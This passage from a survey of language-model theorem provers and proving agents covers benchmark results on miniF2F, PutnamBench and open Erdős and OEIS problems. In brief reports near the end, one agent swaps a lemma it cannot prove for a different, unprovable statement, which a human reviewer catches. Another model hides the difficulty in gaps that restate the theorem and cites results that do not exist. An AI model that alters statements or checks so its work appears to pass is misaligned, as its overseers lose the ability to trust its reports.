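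With the same number of model calls, repair added 1.5 percentage points, or about 95 theorems. The version with repair used half its calls to write first drafts and the other half to repair them. The gain is larger, 4.2 points, when one draft followed by one repair is compared with one draft alone, but the version with repair then uses twice as many calls.

First and colleagues also trained a repair model on the same data without the error messages. With the same amount of compute, it did no better than drawing fresh proofs from the generation model, so the gain from repair came from the error messages. They measured this gain only on the smaller model without context, so the 1.5 points can't simply be added to the best score of 47.9%.

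Context helped Baldur more than anything else First and colleagues tried, and much more than using a model nearly eight times as large. They looked at five theorems that Baldur proved only with context, and in three of them the model had copied and adapted a nearby proof. Such copying is useful when extending an existing library but would help less in a new project. The test theorems also come from a random split, which can inflate scores, and Minerva, the Google model Baldur is built on, may have been pre-trained on some of the Isabelle proofs.

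Thor proved more theorems than Baldur, but the two often succeed on different ones. Together they prove 65.7%, compared with 57.0% for Thor alone. Some of this gain comes from making more attempts, since ten different versions of Baldur together prove 58.0%, but that is well below what Thor and a single version of Baldur prove together.

### A sketch with three gaps

A model that writes a whole proof has to get both the plan and the details right. A proof sketch lets it write only the plan. The sketch is a formal proof whose intermediate claims have no justification yet, and another program tries to prove each of them. Jiang, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Draft, Sketch, and Prove*, took this approach in Isabelle. (Jiang also led the work on Thor.) Their method has three stages:

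1. A person or a language model writes a proof in ordinary mathematical language.
2. A language model turns it into a formal sketch with gaps.
3. An automatic prover tries to fill every gap.

The first problem of the 1959 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for a proof that the fraction (21n + 4)/(14n + 3) is in lowest terms for every natural number n. Minerva's informal proof uses Euclid's algorithm, which repeatedly divides with remainder. Cut down to three lines, the sketch looks like this:

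```
theorem "gcd (21*n + 4) (14*n + 3) = (1::nat)"
proof -
  have c0: "21*n + 4 = (14*n + 3) + (7*n + 1)"   <gap 1>
  have c1: "14*n + 3 = 2*(7*n + 1) + 1"          <gap 2>
  show ?thesis using c0 c1                       <gap 3>
qed
```

Gaps 1 and 2 are school algebra, and Isabelle's `auto` tactic proves claims like these. Gap 3 needs a longer argument. By `c0`, any number that divides both 21n + 4 and 14n + 3 also divides 7n + 1, and by `c1`, it then divides 1. In the full version, Sledgehammer closed the corresponding gap with a line that cites twelve facts, including the rule that adding a multiple of one number to the other does not change their greatest common divisor.

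Each gap is a separate, smaller problem for the prover. But the prover has to fill every gap, and no prover can fill one if the model's claim there is false.

Jiang and colleagues generated the sketches with Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, without training it further. They wrote 20 example sketches by hand and put three in each prompt, followed by the new problem and its informal proof. In each example sketch, they copied pieces of that example's informal proof as comments next to the matching formal steps. To fill the gaps in a generated sketch, the prover tried 11 common tactics and then Sledgehammer. They generated 100 sketches for each problem.

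| Setting | miniF2F test problems proved |
|---|---|
| Tactics and Sledgehammer, no sketch | 20.9% |
| Sketches from human informal proofs | 39.3% |
| Sketches from informal proofs by Minerva (540 billion parameters) | 38.9% |
| Human informal proofs, but no comments in the sketches | 36.5% |
| No informal proofs | 34.0% |
| Complete formal proofs instead of sketches | 30.3% |

The largest drop, nine points or about 22 problems, is in the last row, where Codex had to write every detail itself. Removing the informal proof reduces the number of problems solved by about 13, which is less than one might expect, perhaps because an Isabelle sketch already reads much like an informal proof.

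The informal proof doesn't have to be correct. Jiang and colleagues read 50 of Minerva's informal proofs that had led to successful formal ones. Sixteen contained a clear mistake, and five were nonsense that only restated the conclusion. In 13 of these 21 cases, the automatic prover could solve the problem with almost no help. In the other eight, Codex skipped the wrong step or wrote a correct version of it in the sketch.

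Using many different drafts also helped. The method solved the 1959 problem from Minerva's draft but not from the human proof, possibly because the human proof left steps that were too large for the prover. With 200 sketches per problem, Minerva's drafts led to 209 proofs across the 488 problems in miniF2F, compared with 203 from the human drafts.

### DSP+ and the prover in the gaps

For a few years the method worked poorly outside Isabelle. Two attempts to rebuild it in Lean 4 proved at most 28% and 31% of miniF2F, even with newer models. Cao, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving DSP for Advanced Theorem Proving in the Era of Reasoning Models*, explain this by the weakness of Lean's search tactic Aesop compared with Sledgehammer. Their own version, DSP+, uses a different model at each stage:

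- QwQ-32B, an open model trained to reason at length, writes a short draft. DSP+ deletes the reasoning and keeps only the key formulas, so that the next model isn't swamped.
- DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model, writes the sketch. For every claim it also names the earlier hypotheses that the proof should need, since provers do worse when a goal comes with many irrelevant ones.
- BFS-Prover, the step generator that Xin and colleagues trained for best-first search, proposes tactics inside Aesop to close the gaps.

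DSP+ also repairs sketches that contain errors. If Lean can't read the statement of a claim, the program comments out that claim and everything that depends on it. If the error is in a line of a claim's proof, it replaces that line and its dependents with `sorry`, leaving another gap. Cao and colleagues found that accuracy clearly dropped when they removed either this step or the hints about hypotheses.

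With 1,024 attempts per problem, DSP+ proved 79.5% of the miniF2F test problems, and 80.7% when the larger reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote the drafts. Combining several choices of models raised the total to 83.6%. Unfinished gaps also helped Cao and colleagues find eight miniF2F problems with faulty formal statements.

Cao and colleagues trained no new models for DSP+, but it relies heavily on BFS-Prover, which had already been trained. With 128 attempts, DSP+ proved 74.2% of the problems, but only 47.5% when common Lean tactics filled the gaps instead of BFS-Prover. BFS-Prover alone had proved 70.8%, though with a much larger search. The sketch mainly helps a trained prover solve more problems with less search, by giving it goals it can finish in a few steps.

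### Reasoning before the proof

Several provers from 2025 write a long chain of reasoning before a complete Lean proof. The reasoning partly makes up for the proof states that a whole-proof model does not receive. In it, the model can predict which goals should remain after an induction, or abandon a failing approach and try another, before it writes any Lean code.

Kimina-Prover Preview, a 72-billion-parameter model from Project Numina and the Kimi team at the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came out in April 2025. Its reasoning follows a fixed pattern that mixes ordinary mathematical language with fragments of Lean, to keep the plan close to the final code. According to Li (2025), in *Kimina-Prover Preview*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet generated the first training examples, about 20,000 of them. The team gave it finished formal proofs with informal versions and had it write reasoning that could have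 led to the formal proofs.

The team then trained the model with reinforcement learning. The model wrote proofs, Lean checked them, and the training made successful outputs more likely. The model could drop its reasoning pattern during training, which the team calls format collapse, so the team filtered out outputs that broke the format. *GDEPO* (2026), a paper on a rival training method, adds that the training also limited how far the model could move from a reference version of itself.

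Kimina-Prover Preview proved 52.9% of the miniF2F test problems with one attempt per problem, 68.9% with 32 and 80.7% with 8,192. With 32 attempts, it did about as well as HunyuanProver, a step-by-step prover, did with 600 searches per problem. The two systems also used very different models, so these figures do not show how much the reasoning contributed.

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 provides a better test because it can write proofs with or without reasoning, depending on the prompt. Its training starts from sketches, as Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, describe:

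1. DeepSeek-V3 analyzes a problem in ordinary language and writes a Lean sketch, a series of `have` statements that each end in `sorry`.
2. A program turns every claim into a separate theorem, with the earlier claims as hypotheses.
3. A prover with 7 billion parameters tries to prove each one.
4. If it succeeds with all of them, the program joins the pieces into a complete proof and attaches it to DeepSeek-V3's original reasoning.

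Ren and colleagues kept the problems that the small prover could not solve in one piece but could solve claim by claim. This gave them only hundreds of examples, but each one shows how informal reasoning becomes a proof that Lean accepts. They trained a 671-billion-parameter model on these examples and on a larger set of proofs with no accompanying reasoning, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. In each round, the model wrote 32 proofs for each of 256 problems and received a reward of 1 for each proof that Lean accepted and 0 for any other.

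Early in this stage of training, the model's final proofs often did not follow the plan in its reasoning. Ren and colleagues added a reward for including every claim from the plan in the finished proof, and report that this improved accuracy, especially on theorems that need many steps.

The claims were also useful as training problems. The model learns nothing from a hard problem it never solves, but it may just manage to prove some of the claims in that problem's sketch. Ren and colleagues added each claim to the problem set in two versions, one with the earlier claims as hypotheses and one without them.

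Here is how the two modes of the 671-billion-parameter model did on the miniF2F test problems:

| Mode | Tokens per attempt | 1 attempt | 32 attempts | 8,192 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 762 | 59.5% | 73.8% | 78.3% |
| With reasoning | 6,752 | 61.9% | 82.4% | 88.9% |

Reasoning makes an attempt about nine times as long, so comparing equal numbers of attempts favors it, but it also proves more for the same number of tokens. With reasoning, 32 attempts use about 216,000 tokens and prove 82.4% of the problems, while 8,192 attempts without it use more than 6 million tokens and prove 78.3%. On a single attempt the two modes are only 2.4 points apart, which is within about two standard deviations. The gap grows with more attempts, as one would expect if reasoning leads the model to try different ideas each time, while direct proofs tend to vary a single idea.

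The comparison is imperfect because the reinforcement learning stage trained the mode with reasoning, which may account for some of its lead. The other mode also isn't entirely free of reasoning. Ren and colleagues noticed that the large model often put short natural-language comments in its Lean code, although the prompt did not ask for them.

On PutnamBench, the large model solved 49 of 658 problems with reasoning and 16 without, both in 1,024 attempts. (A later paper on a rival prover credits it with 47.)

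### Correcting proofs with Lean's errors

Goedel-Prover-V2 brings Baldur's idea of repair into this kind of model. After a failed proof, the program gives Lean's error messages back to the model along with its earlier attempt, and the model reasons again and writes a new proof. Baldur needed a separate repair model, but here one model does both jobs. It comes in two sizes, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, both based on Qwen3, an open general-purpose model. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Goedel-Prover-V2*, trained it in stages:

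1. The two DeepSeek-Prover-V2 models wrote a large number of proofs, and Qwen3 trained on those that worked.
2. The new model and the larger DeepSeek model produced examples of corrected proofs, and the new model trained on these too.
3. It practiced on new problems of suitable difficulty.
4. In reinforcement learning, half of the inputs asked for a new proof and half for the correction of a failed one.

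For step 3, Lin and colleagues extracted easier problems from failed proofs. A Lean tactic called `extract_goal` writes out an unsolved goal, with its hypotheses, as a separate theorem. That theorem may be false if the failed proof made a wrong step, so they also added its negation to the problem set. They also had a general-purpose model write simpler versions of unsolved problems and harder versions of solved ones, and translated these into Lean.

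Good translations of problems into formal statements matter for training because a model learns little from practicing on faulty ones. When people checked a sample from an older collection, they found that over 80% of its unsolved problems had faulty formal statements. Lin and colleagues trained a new translator, which gave acceptable results for 228 of 300 test problems, compared with 161 for Kimina's.

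They also found that late in training the model improved on single attempts but did worse when given 32, because its proofs became too similar. To counter this, after each stage they averaged the trained model's parameters with those of the model it had started from. Averaging makes the proofs more varied but lowers accuracy on single attempts somewhat.

| Goedel-Prover-V2, 32 billion parameters | 32 attempts | 64 | 128 | 1,024 | 8,192 |
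|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without correction | 88.1% | 89.8% | 90.5% | 91.8% | 92.2% |
| With up to two corrections | 90.4% | 91.4% | 91.9% | 92.6% | not tested |

Correction adds 2.3 points on miniF2F at 32 attempts, but the gain in this setting almost disappears when measured by proofs instead of attempts. With two corrections, one attempt can contain three proofs, so 32 attempts can contain 96. Without correction, the model reached 89.8% with 64 proofs and 90.5% with 128.

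The evidence for correction is stronger in other tests. On PutnamBench, correction raised the number of problems solved in 32 attempts from 43 to 57, and with 184 attempts the total was 86. Lin and colleagues then gave the model a longer input and up to five corrections per attempt on miniF2F. It proved 92.7% of the problems with 32 attempts each, which is at most 192 proofs per problem. Without correction, it had reached 92.2% with 8,192 attempts.

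In the same setting, they tested which inputs the model needs. Its score fell clearly when it received the failed proofs without Lean's error messages, but only slightly without its own earlier reasoning. Baldur's control had given a similar result two years before, with a much weaker model and another proof assistant.

Lin and colleagues also tried a more targeted repair. They used Lean's errors and `extract_goal` to find the part of a proof that failed, had the model prove only that part, and put the result back into the proof. For the same amount of computing, this raised the score by one to two points.

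### Sketches within sketches

Long proofs are still hard to write in one attempt, so newer systems fall back on sketches when a direct attempt fails. *Gödel's Poetry* (Davis, 2025) describes a system that first has Goedel-Prover-V2 write and correct a full proof. If that fails, the general-purpose model GPT-5 writes a sketch that splits the theorem into smaller claims, and Lean checks that the claims together imply the theorem. Each claim then goes through the same process and can get its own sketch, down to 20 levels. When a branch goes too deep, the system returns to an earlier level and splits the theorem there differently. Hilbert, a similar system from Apple, proved 99.2% of the problems in miniF2F and 70.0% of those in PutnamBench.

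Lean's check can't distinguish a sketch that makes the problem easier from one that only moves the problem into a gap. Davis gives a sketch for the theorem that there are infinitely many primes. It has five claims, and the fifth is the theorem itself, followed by a line that cites it, so Lean would accept the sketch whatever the other four claims were. Two of those four are identical, both stating that the product of all primes up to n exists. The sketch is still useful because the other two contain the real argument, that the product plus 1 has a prime divisor and that this divisor is greater than n. With these available, the fifth claim is easy.

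### How whole proofs caught up with search

In 2022, Jiang and colleagues pointed out that search-based provers mostly used models with fewer than a billion parameters, because each proof took so many model calls. A method that makes one call per attempt can use a far larger model and draw on what it has learned from other mathematics and code. Whole-proof provers therefore benefit directly from progress in general-purpose and coding models such as Codex, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3.

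Reasoning then removed much of the disadvantage of not seeing proof states, but it made outputs longer, at first much longer. Kimina-Prover Preview used about 82 million tokens per problem to reach its 80.7%, if every attempt ran. DSP+ reached the same score with about 17 million, most of them from a model a tenth of the size.

Later models needed far fewer attempts. Goedel-Prover-V2 proved 88.1% of the problems in 32 attempts each, writing at most 30,000 tokens per attempt, or under a million per problem. The first BFS-Prover proved 70.8% and could propose up to 2.5 million tactics per problem. Even at ten tokens per tactic, that is about 25 times as many tokens. BFS-Prover's model is smaller, but by less than a factor of five.

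Faster checking also helped. Whole proofs are easy to check in parallel because no proof has to wait for another. *Kimina Lean Server* describes a tool that runs many Lean processes at once and keeps imported libraries in memory between requests, which makes it 1.5 to 2 times as fast as earlier tools. Reinforcement learning on whole proofs depends on fast checking, since DeepSeek-Prover-V2's training, for example, produced more than 8,000 proofs per round.

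Search methods also improved. BFS-Prover-V2's best score without a planner, 86.1%, is close enough to that of Goedel-Prover-V2 at the same size that differences in training data could explain the gap, and none of these experiments used both methods on the same model.

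## General-purpose models as proving agents

Baldur's repair model and Goedel-Prover-V2 were trained on failed proofs to use error messages. GPT-4 had no such training, but a program can put the error message into its prompt. COPRA, built by Thakur and colleagues in 2023, asks GPT-4 for one tactic, runs the tactic in Lean or Rocq, adds the outcome to the next prompt and asks again. Programs that run a model in such a loop are now called agents, and by 2026 they led the rankings on PutnamBench.

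### COPRA's search

COPRA searches depth first, which means that it follows one line of proof as far as it can before backing up. It keeps a stack of the proof states on the current path and, for each state, a list of tactics that have failed there. At a state O it goes through these steps:

1. It puts O on the stack and looks up lemmas that share words with the goal, using the BM25 formula. For Lean it searches mathlib. For Rocq it searches proofs from the same software project.
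2. It builds a prompt from the open goals, the steps so far, the tactics that failed at O, the last error message and the lemmas.
3. GPT-4 answers with one tactic, and the proof assistant runs it.
4. If no goals remain, the proof is complete. If the tactic fails or makes no progress, COPRA adds it to the list for O and returns to step 2. Otherwise it moves to the new state and starts again at step 1.

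After a few queries at one state, COPRA takes that state off the stack and returns to the one before it.

A tactic makes no progress if the new state O₁ is at least as hard as a state O₂ already on the stack, meaning that every goal of O₂ is still open in O₁, with the same hypotheses or fewer. With g for a goal and h for its hypotheses, Thakur and colleagues write this as

$$O_1 \sqsupseteq O_2 \iff \text{for every } (g,h) \in O_2 \text{ there is a } (g,h') \in O_1 \text{ with } h' \subseteq h$$

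COPRA rejects a tactic that swaps the factors of x · x, because the goal stays the same. The check also rejects a rewrite that undoes an earlier one. It doesn't catch a tactic that adds a useless fact, because the extra hypothesis means the new state no longer counts as at least as hard as the old one.

### Four queries about an even number

One of Thakur and colleagues' examples is the theorem that if x % 2 = 0, then (x · x) % 2 = 0, where % gives the remainder of a division. When GPT-4 was asked for the whole proof at once, Lean rejected its answer because it gave the hypothesis x % 2 = 0 to a lemma that needs a proof that 2 divides x.

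In COPRA, the first step is `intro h`, which turns the assumption x % 2 = 0 into a hypothesis named `h`. The next four queries go like this:

| Query | Goal | Tactic from GPT-4 | Result in Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x · x % 2 = 0 | `rw h` | error, because x % 2 does not occur in the goal |
| 2 | the same | `apply nat.mul_mod_right` | error, because the lemma is about a · b % a |
| 3 | the same | `rw nat.mul_mod` | new goal, (x % 2) · (x % 2) % 2 = 0 |
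| 4 | the new goal | `rw h` | each x % 2 becomes 0 |

Two more short steps finish the proof. The tactic `rw h` fails in query 1 but works in query 4. COPRA can try it again because each list of failed tactics applies to only one state.

Thakur and colleagues set the temperature to 0, so GPT-4 would give almost the same answer to the same prompt. A second query at a state is useful only because the prompt has changed. In query 3, for instance, the prompt contains the full error from query 2 and lists `rw h` among the steps to avoid.

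### What the loop added to GPT-4

Each prover in this table had ten minutes per problem on the miniF2F test set, except in the last row, where COPRA had twenty.

| Prover | Queries per problem, at most | Problems proved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, one complete proof | 1 | 2.8% |
| COPRA with GPT-3.5 | 60 | 9.0% |
| GPT-4, one complete proof | 1 | 13.5% |
| GPT-4, repeated complete proofs | 60 | 16.0% |
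| COPRA without backtracking | 60 | 24.6% |
| ReProver | 3,751 | 25.0% |
| COPRA | 60 | 26.6% |
| COPRA with retrieval | 60 | 29.1% |
| COPRA with retrieval and informal proofs | 60 | 29.9% |
| The same with more queries | 100 | 30.7% |

COPRA proved 65 of the 244 problems, about twice as many as GPT-4 proved in one direct attempt and 26 more than GPT-4 proved in repeated attempts. Backtracking accounts for only five of the 65. Most of the proofs were short, and successes took an average of 3.8 queries, so COPRA seldom had many steps to undo.

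COPRA proved four more problems than ReProver, which is too small a difference to mean much. The difference in effort is clearer. ReProver averaged 123 queries for each problem it proved. COPRA found its proofs in 67 seconds on average, against 301 for ReProver, even though a GPT-4 query took about 13 seconds and a ReProver query half a second.

The gains from retrieval and informal proofs are harder to interpret. COPRA first searches without either. If that search ends early, COPRA searches again with retrieved lemmas and then with an informal proof written by GPT-4, all within the same 60 queries. The six problems added by retrieval therefore come from a second search as well as from the lemmas. The lemma was essential in at least one case, a problem that asks for a proof that n = 70 given gcd(n, 40) = 10 and lcm(n, 40) = 280. COPRA retrieved the lemma that the product of two numbers equals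 the product of their gcd and lcm, and the proof follows in two steps. ReProver failed on this problem.

Thakur and colleagues also tested COPRA on theorems from CompCert, the C compiler verified in Rocq. GPT-4 was too expensive to run on all 501 theorems in the test set, so they used the 98 that an earlier prover, Proverbot9001, had already proved, plus 20 chosen at random from the rest. COPRA proved 57 of these 118, GPT-4 writing whole proofs proved 36, and GPT-3.5 proved 10. With equal numbers of queries, COPRA did slightly better than Proverbot9001. But the theorems Proverbot9001 had already proved make up 83% of this sample and only 20% of the full set, so COPRA's success rate on all of CompCert would probably be well below its 48% here.

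### Had GPT-4 seen the problems?

OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data, so the model may have seen miniF2F in training. Thakur and colleagues compared COPRA's proofs with the Lean proofs in the public miniF2F repository, which cover only 80 of the 244 test problems. The best version of COPRA found 75 proofs, 19 of them for problems with no proof in the repository. Twenty-two match a published proof exactly, but 17 of these are a single call to a standard tactic such as `linarith`, which many people would write independently. COPRA reproduced none of the longer published proofs.

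This is good evidence that COPRA did not copy Lean proofs, but GPT-4's training data could have included the solutions in ordinary English. Thakur and colleagues raise this possibility when they discuss rival systems that start from informal proofs. A memorized solution also helps with choosing tactics, and COPRA's first prompt contains the whole theorem as its goal. GPT-4's weak results when writing complete proofs show that memorized solutions were not enough, but not how much they contributed.

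### A minimal agent in 2026

Later models write far better Lean, and the loop has grown from one tactic to a whole proof. Requena, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*, built a deliberately simple agent, AxProverBase, to measure what each part contributes. Each round has four stages:

1. A general-purpose model receives the file with the theorem and its notes from earlier rounds. It may run one batch of searches, in mathlib or on the web, and then writes a complete proof.
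2. Lean compiles the proof. If it fails, the agent receives the errors. If it compiles but contains the placeholder `sorry`, the agent receives the goals at those gaps, so it can build up a proof over several rounds.
3. If the proof is complete, a second model call checks that the theorem has not changed and looks for tricks that the automatic checks could miss.
4. After a failure, the model updates its notes, a short text that works like a lab notebook.

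The agent stops after 50 rounds. Like COPRA, it uses error messages, a record of failures and library search, but it applies them to whole proofs.

Requena and colleagues added the parts one at a time and tested them on 100 PutnamBench problems with Claude Opus 4.5. Error messages gave the largest gain. Without the loop, each model solved only about 5% of the problems in 20 independent attempts per problem, and more attempts barely helped on the hardest ones.

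Memory gave the second-largest gain, and search tools gave the smallest. An agent whose prompt includes only its last attempt tends to repeat older mistakes. Keeping the last five attempts in the prompt helped, and letting the model write its own notes worked better still, with about 7% more theorems proved at a 20% lower cost.

The loop also widened the gaps between models, which all scored about the same on their own. Inside the agent, the Claude models proved about three times as many theorems as the Gemini models, mainly because Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro kept importing files that do not exist or that belong to older versions of Lean and mathlib, although the prompt named the right versions. Such imports caused 56% of Gemini 3 Flash's errors and 33% of Gemini 3 Pro's, compared with about 1% or less for the Claude models. An agent built on a general-purpose model needs no retraining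 when mathlib changes, but these errors show that its knowledge of the library can still be out of date.

With a larger reasoning budget, the agent proved 54.7% of PutnamBench and 59.0% of LeanCat, the category theory problems, in one run each. Claude Opus 4.5 by itself had proved 8.25% of LeanCat in one attempt and 12% in four. The average cost across the benchmarks was $12.60 per problem, including failures. These scores partly measure how well the agent looks things up, because solutions to Putnam problems are on the web and the agent could search it. Requena and colleagues allowed web search on purpose because they consider the main difficulty to be writing Lean that compiles, rather than finding the argument.

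The same loop also works with models that anyone can download. *Eureka* (2026) describes a free public service that takes Lean files with `sorry` in place of proofs and returns completed files. An open-weight model writes the proofs, and Comparator checks them before the user receives them.

### Other ways to build an agent

*Numina-Lean-Agent* gives Claude Code a set of tools for Lean and lets the model decide when to use them, instead of adding its own proving loop. The tools check code, search libraries, produce detailed proofs in ordinary language, and let the model consult other language models about its plan. With Claude Opus 4.5, the agent solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition.

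This freedom is expensive. Xu and colleagues report a budget of about $50 per problem, rising to $1,000 for the hardest. They attribute much of the cost of coding agents to the number of tool calls, because each call sends the whole conversation back to the model. On problems that both agents solved, their tree-editing agent made 3.9 to 8.9 times fewer tool calls than Amazon's Isabelle agent and cost 2.3 to 4.7 times less.

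Seed-Prover 1.5, from ByteDance, combines a model trained for Lean with an agent. The first Seed-Prover broke a problem into lemmas and kept the ones it had proved, so it could reuse them after a failed attempt. Version 1.5 combines this method with library search, proof sketches and an engine for geometry problems. Requena and colleagues list its score on PutnamBench as 87.9%, with a computing budget per problem equal to ten days on one Nvidia H20 chip. That is far above the minimal agent's 54.7%, but it took much more computing and special training.

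A general-purpose model can also do the part of a problem that involves no Lean, such as finding the answer that a competition problem asks for. In *Discover and Prove* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026), the open model GPT-OSS-120B solves the problem in ordinary language, checks its solution for errors and revises it. It then writes its answer into the Lean statement, and Goedel-Prover-V2 proves the result. If the answer is wrong, the statement is usually false and cannot be proved. On the 340 PutnamBench problems that ask for an answer, models found the right one more than 80% of the time, but the combined system proved only 19. Most of the difficulty was therefore in the formal proof, at least for a prover of that strength.

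### Four agents and 353 open statements

Google DeepMind applied these ideas to unsolved problems. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, a framework for agents built on Gemini 3.1 Pro. An agent receives a Lean file in which `sorry` takes the place of the proof and markers surround the parts it may change. For a yes-or-no question, one of these parts is the answer, which the agent can set to true or false before proving it correct.

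The basic agent runs several copies of the model independently. Each copy edits its own file piece by piece. Lean compiles the file after every edit and returns any errors. If gaps remain at the end of a session, the model adds a comment on what it has learned, and the next session starts from that file. A checker restores the previous version if the model has tampered with the theorem.

The full agent adds two things. The first is AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's trained prover, which tries to fill the gaps. It may return a proof, a disproof, or a report of failure.

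For example, Erdős problem 125 asks whether the sums a + b make up a positive share of the whole numbers (positive lower density), where a has only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 and b has only those digits in base 4. In one session, the model set the answer to false and wrote a proof that left four steps unproved. AlphaProof proved three but not the fourth, which contained the central claim. The model then split that claim into smaller ones, first that some powers of 3 and 4 lie very close together, and second that the sums leave large gaps near those powers. AlphaProof proved everything that was left.

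The second addition is a shared collection of unfinished proofs. An evolutionary search needs to know which candidates are better, but Lean reports only whether a proof is complete. A cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, therefore ranks seven unfinished proofs at a time. Its instructions tell it to prefer a proof with routine gaps to one that leaves out the main idea. A program turns the rankings into Elo ratings, like those of chess players, and picks the next proof to work on from the 64 best, using the score

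$$q + 0.2 \cdot \frac{\sqrt{\sum_i V_i}}{v + 1},$$

where q is the rating scaled to lie between 0 and 1, v counts how often the agent has already used this proof, and the sum is the total of these counts over all 64. HyperTree Proof Search uses a similar rule to choose tactics. Here the rule chooses whole files.

The full agent attempted 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, count seven problems among these nine statements, of which four are unambiguously settled. Whether a fifth is settled depends on how one interprets "density". For the other two, the agent proved some of the parts or a variant, and the main question is still open. Bloom runs the website that lists the problems.

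Tsoukalas and colleagues then ran the basic agent on the same nine statements, and it proved them all. The full agent was two to five times cheaper than the basic agent on problems 125 and 138, but cost about twice as much on the others. Adding just AlphaProof to the basic agent lowered the cost on two problems and made little difference on most of the rest. Neither AlphaProof alone nor the basic agent with smaller Gemini models proved any of the nine.

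The comparison favors the full agent because it includes only problems that the full agent had already solved. The basic agent still solved all of them, which makes the result stronger. Nobody has run the basic agent on the other 344 problems, and it may be able to solve some of them. Tsoukalas and colleagues chose the more complicated design because simple loops did poorly on competition problems when they were planning the study. They credit the improvement in simple loops since then to better models and Lean's feedback.

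Both agents can fail in a way that more search does not fix. When Tsoukalas and colleagues read the best-rated unfinished proofs, they often found the whole difficulty left in a single gap that restated the theorem in slightly different words. The model kept doing this even when told not to. In other gaps, it cited results from the literature that did not exist. A finished proof must have no gaps, so these errors waste time but do not produce a false theorem.

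### The same conjectures with a simpler agent

The full agent also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). Adamczewski (2026), in *OEIS Open*, gave the same statements to general-purpose models with only a command line, a text editor and a tool showing the remaining budget. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 (30%) at up to $50 per attempt, GPT-5.5 resolved 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%. Solutions cost $6 to $10 on average, about the same as for AlphaProof Nexus.

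Newer models account for some of this lead, since GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 came out two and three months after Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two totals also count different things, because people had reviewed the formal statements of the 44 and found them correct, whereas Adamczewski used the statements unchecked. In *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures*, a discussion from August 2026, readers quickly found faulty statements. One conjecture is that a sequence has a value for every positive n, but the Lean version also includes n = 0, which the model used to disprove it. In another, the formal statement mixes up two sequences. Both solutions cost about a dollar or less, and Adamczewski advises skepticism about any conjecture that a model settles for under $5.

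Adamczewski also tested more elaborate versions of the agent on 100 of the conjectures. Neither delegating work to copies of the model nor access to 476,000 mathematics papers raised the score, but each tenfold increase in the budget added roughly ten percentage points. At $200 per conjecture, Claude Fable 5 resolved 44% of them.

### The strongest models on harder mathematics

Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 conjectures by Bloom's judgment of their difficulty and interest, because many OEIS conjectures and many of the Erdős problems that AI solved early on had probably received little attention. A model has 72 hours and $300 to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean without human help. GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and four other models resolved none. Some attempts may have failed at formalization, because a model that finds an argument may still have to prove standard results that mathlib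 lacks.

These tests show what the models do with a known set of tools. Much less is public about how laboratories and companies get their own results. Adamczewski and Bloom note that announcements often leave out the number of attempts, the cost and the amount of human guidance. Requena and colleagues found no technical description of Aleph Prover, which led the PutnamBench ranking at the time. OpenAI's October 2026 release did not include a full record of how the model had worked.

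*Numina Fuse* (Asher, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed public account, describing how the team's system for formalizing long papers changed from March to September. The system began as a single agent with Lean tools, then became a fixed sequence of agents that planned the work, wrote formal statements, reviewed them and proved them, with a person checking the result. The sequence partly made up for models that often stopped before finishing a long task. As the models improved, the team removed these controls one by one and let a single strong model decide what to delegate. They did not measure the effect of most of these changes.

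In a comparison for Fuse's routine work, seven models each tried 52 lemmas once. Each model proved between 45 and 52 of them, but the cost per proved lemma ranged from $0.04 to $0.53. Fuse therefore uses a strong model to plan and cheap ones to write most of the proofs.

The largest project formalized a proof of the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, which says that a compact set in space containing a unit segment in every direction must have dimension three. The Lean proof has about 650,000 lines. For several months the team worked in Fuse, with people reviewing the statements. In the last two weeks, one researcher directed Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 without Fuse, and the models formalized the rest of the argument. People kept reviewing the statements because agents could change them. Earlier in the project, an agent that could not prove a lemma had replaced it with a stronger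 one that was impossible to prove, and a mathematician noticed the change in review.

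## Learning from the prover's own proofs

Most of the agents in the last section record what they learn about a problem in notes and leave their model unchanged. A prover can also learn permanently by training on proofs it found itself.

Proof assistants such as Lean and Metamath can check a model's proofs automatically with little computing time, whereas in most subjects someone has to mark a model's answers before it can train on them. So a prover can search for proofs, retrain on the ones that the proof assistant accepts, and search again. If retraining improves its steps, it proves theorems that it missed before, and those proofs become new training examples. People have to supply only statements, which take far less work to write than proofs.

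The prover learns new steps only from its successful proofs. It therefore learns little from theorems it always proves and has no correct steps to copy for those it never proves. It improves by training on the theorems in between, such as those it proves once in twenty attempts, and every round uses some of them up. *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (Polu, Han and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this with chess, where a program that plays against itself always has an opponent of its own strength. Nothing in the prover's setup turns a theorem that is too hard into easier ones, so the prover stops improving when it runs out of statements it can just barely prove.

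### Rounds of searching and retraining

Polu and colleagues took GPT-f's method to Lean and ran many more rounds than the two that Polu and Sutskever had tried in Metamath. They call the procedure expert iteration. The model had 774 million parameters and had already trained on mathlib's human proofs and on some of the PACT tasks. Each round went like this:

1. The current model searched once for a proof of each of mathlib's 25,000 training theorems, with up to 512 expansions and eight samples per expansion.
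2. The program threw away the failed searches, since they held no finished proofs.
3. It pooled the successful searches of all rounds with the human proof steps and removed duplicates. If it had several proofs of the same goal, it recorded the smallest size.
4. It went back to the model trained on human proofs and fine-tuned that model on the pool, in a single pass. The result searched in the next round.

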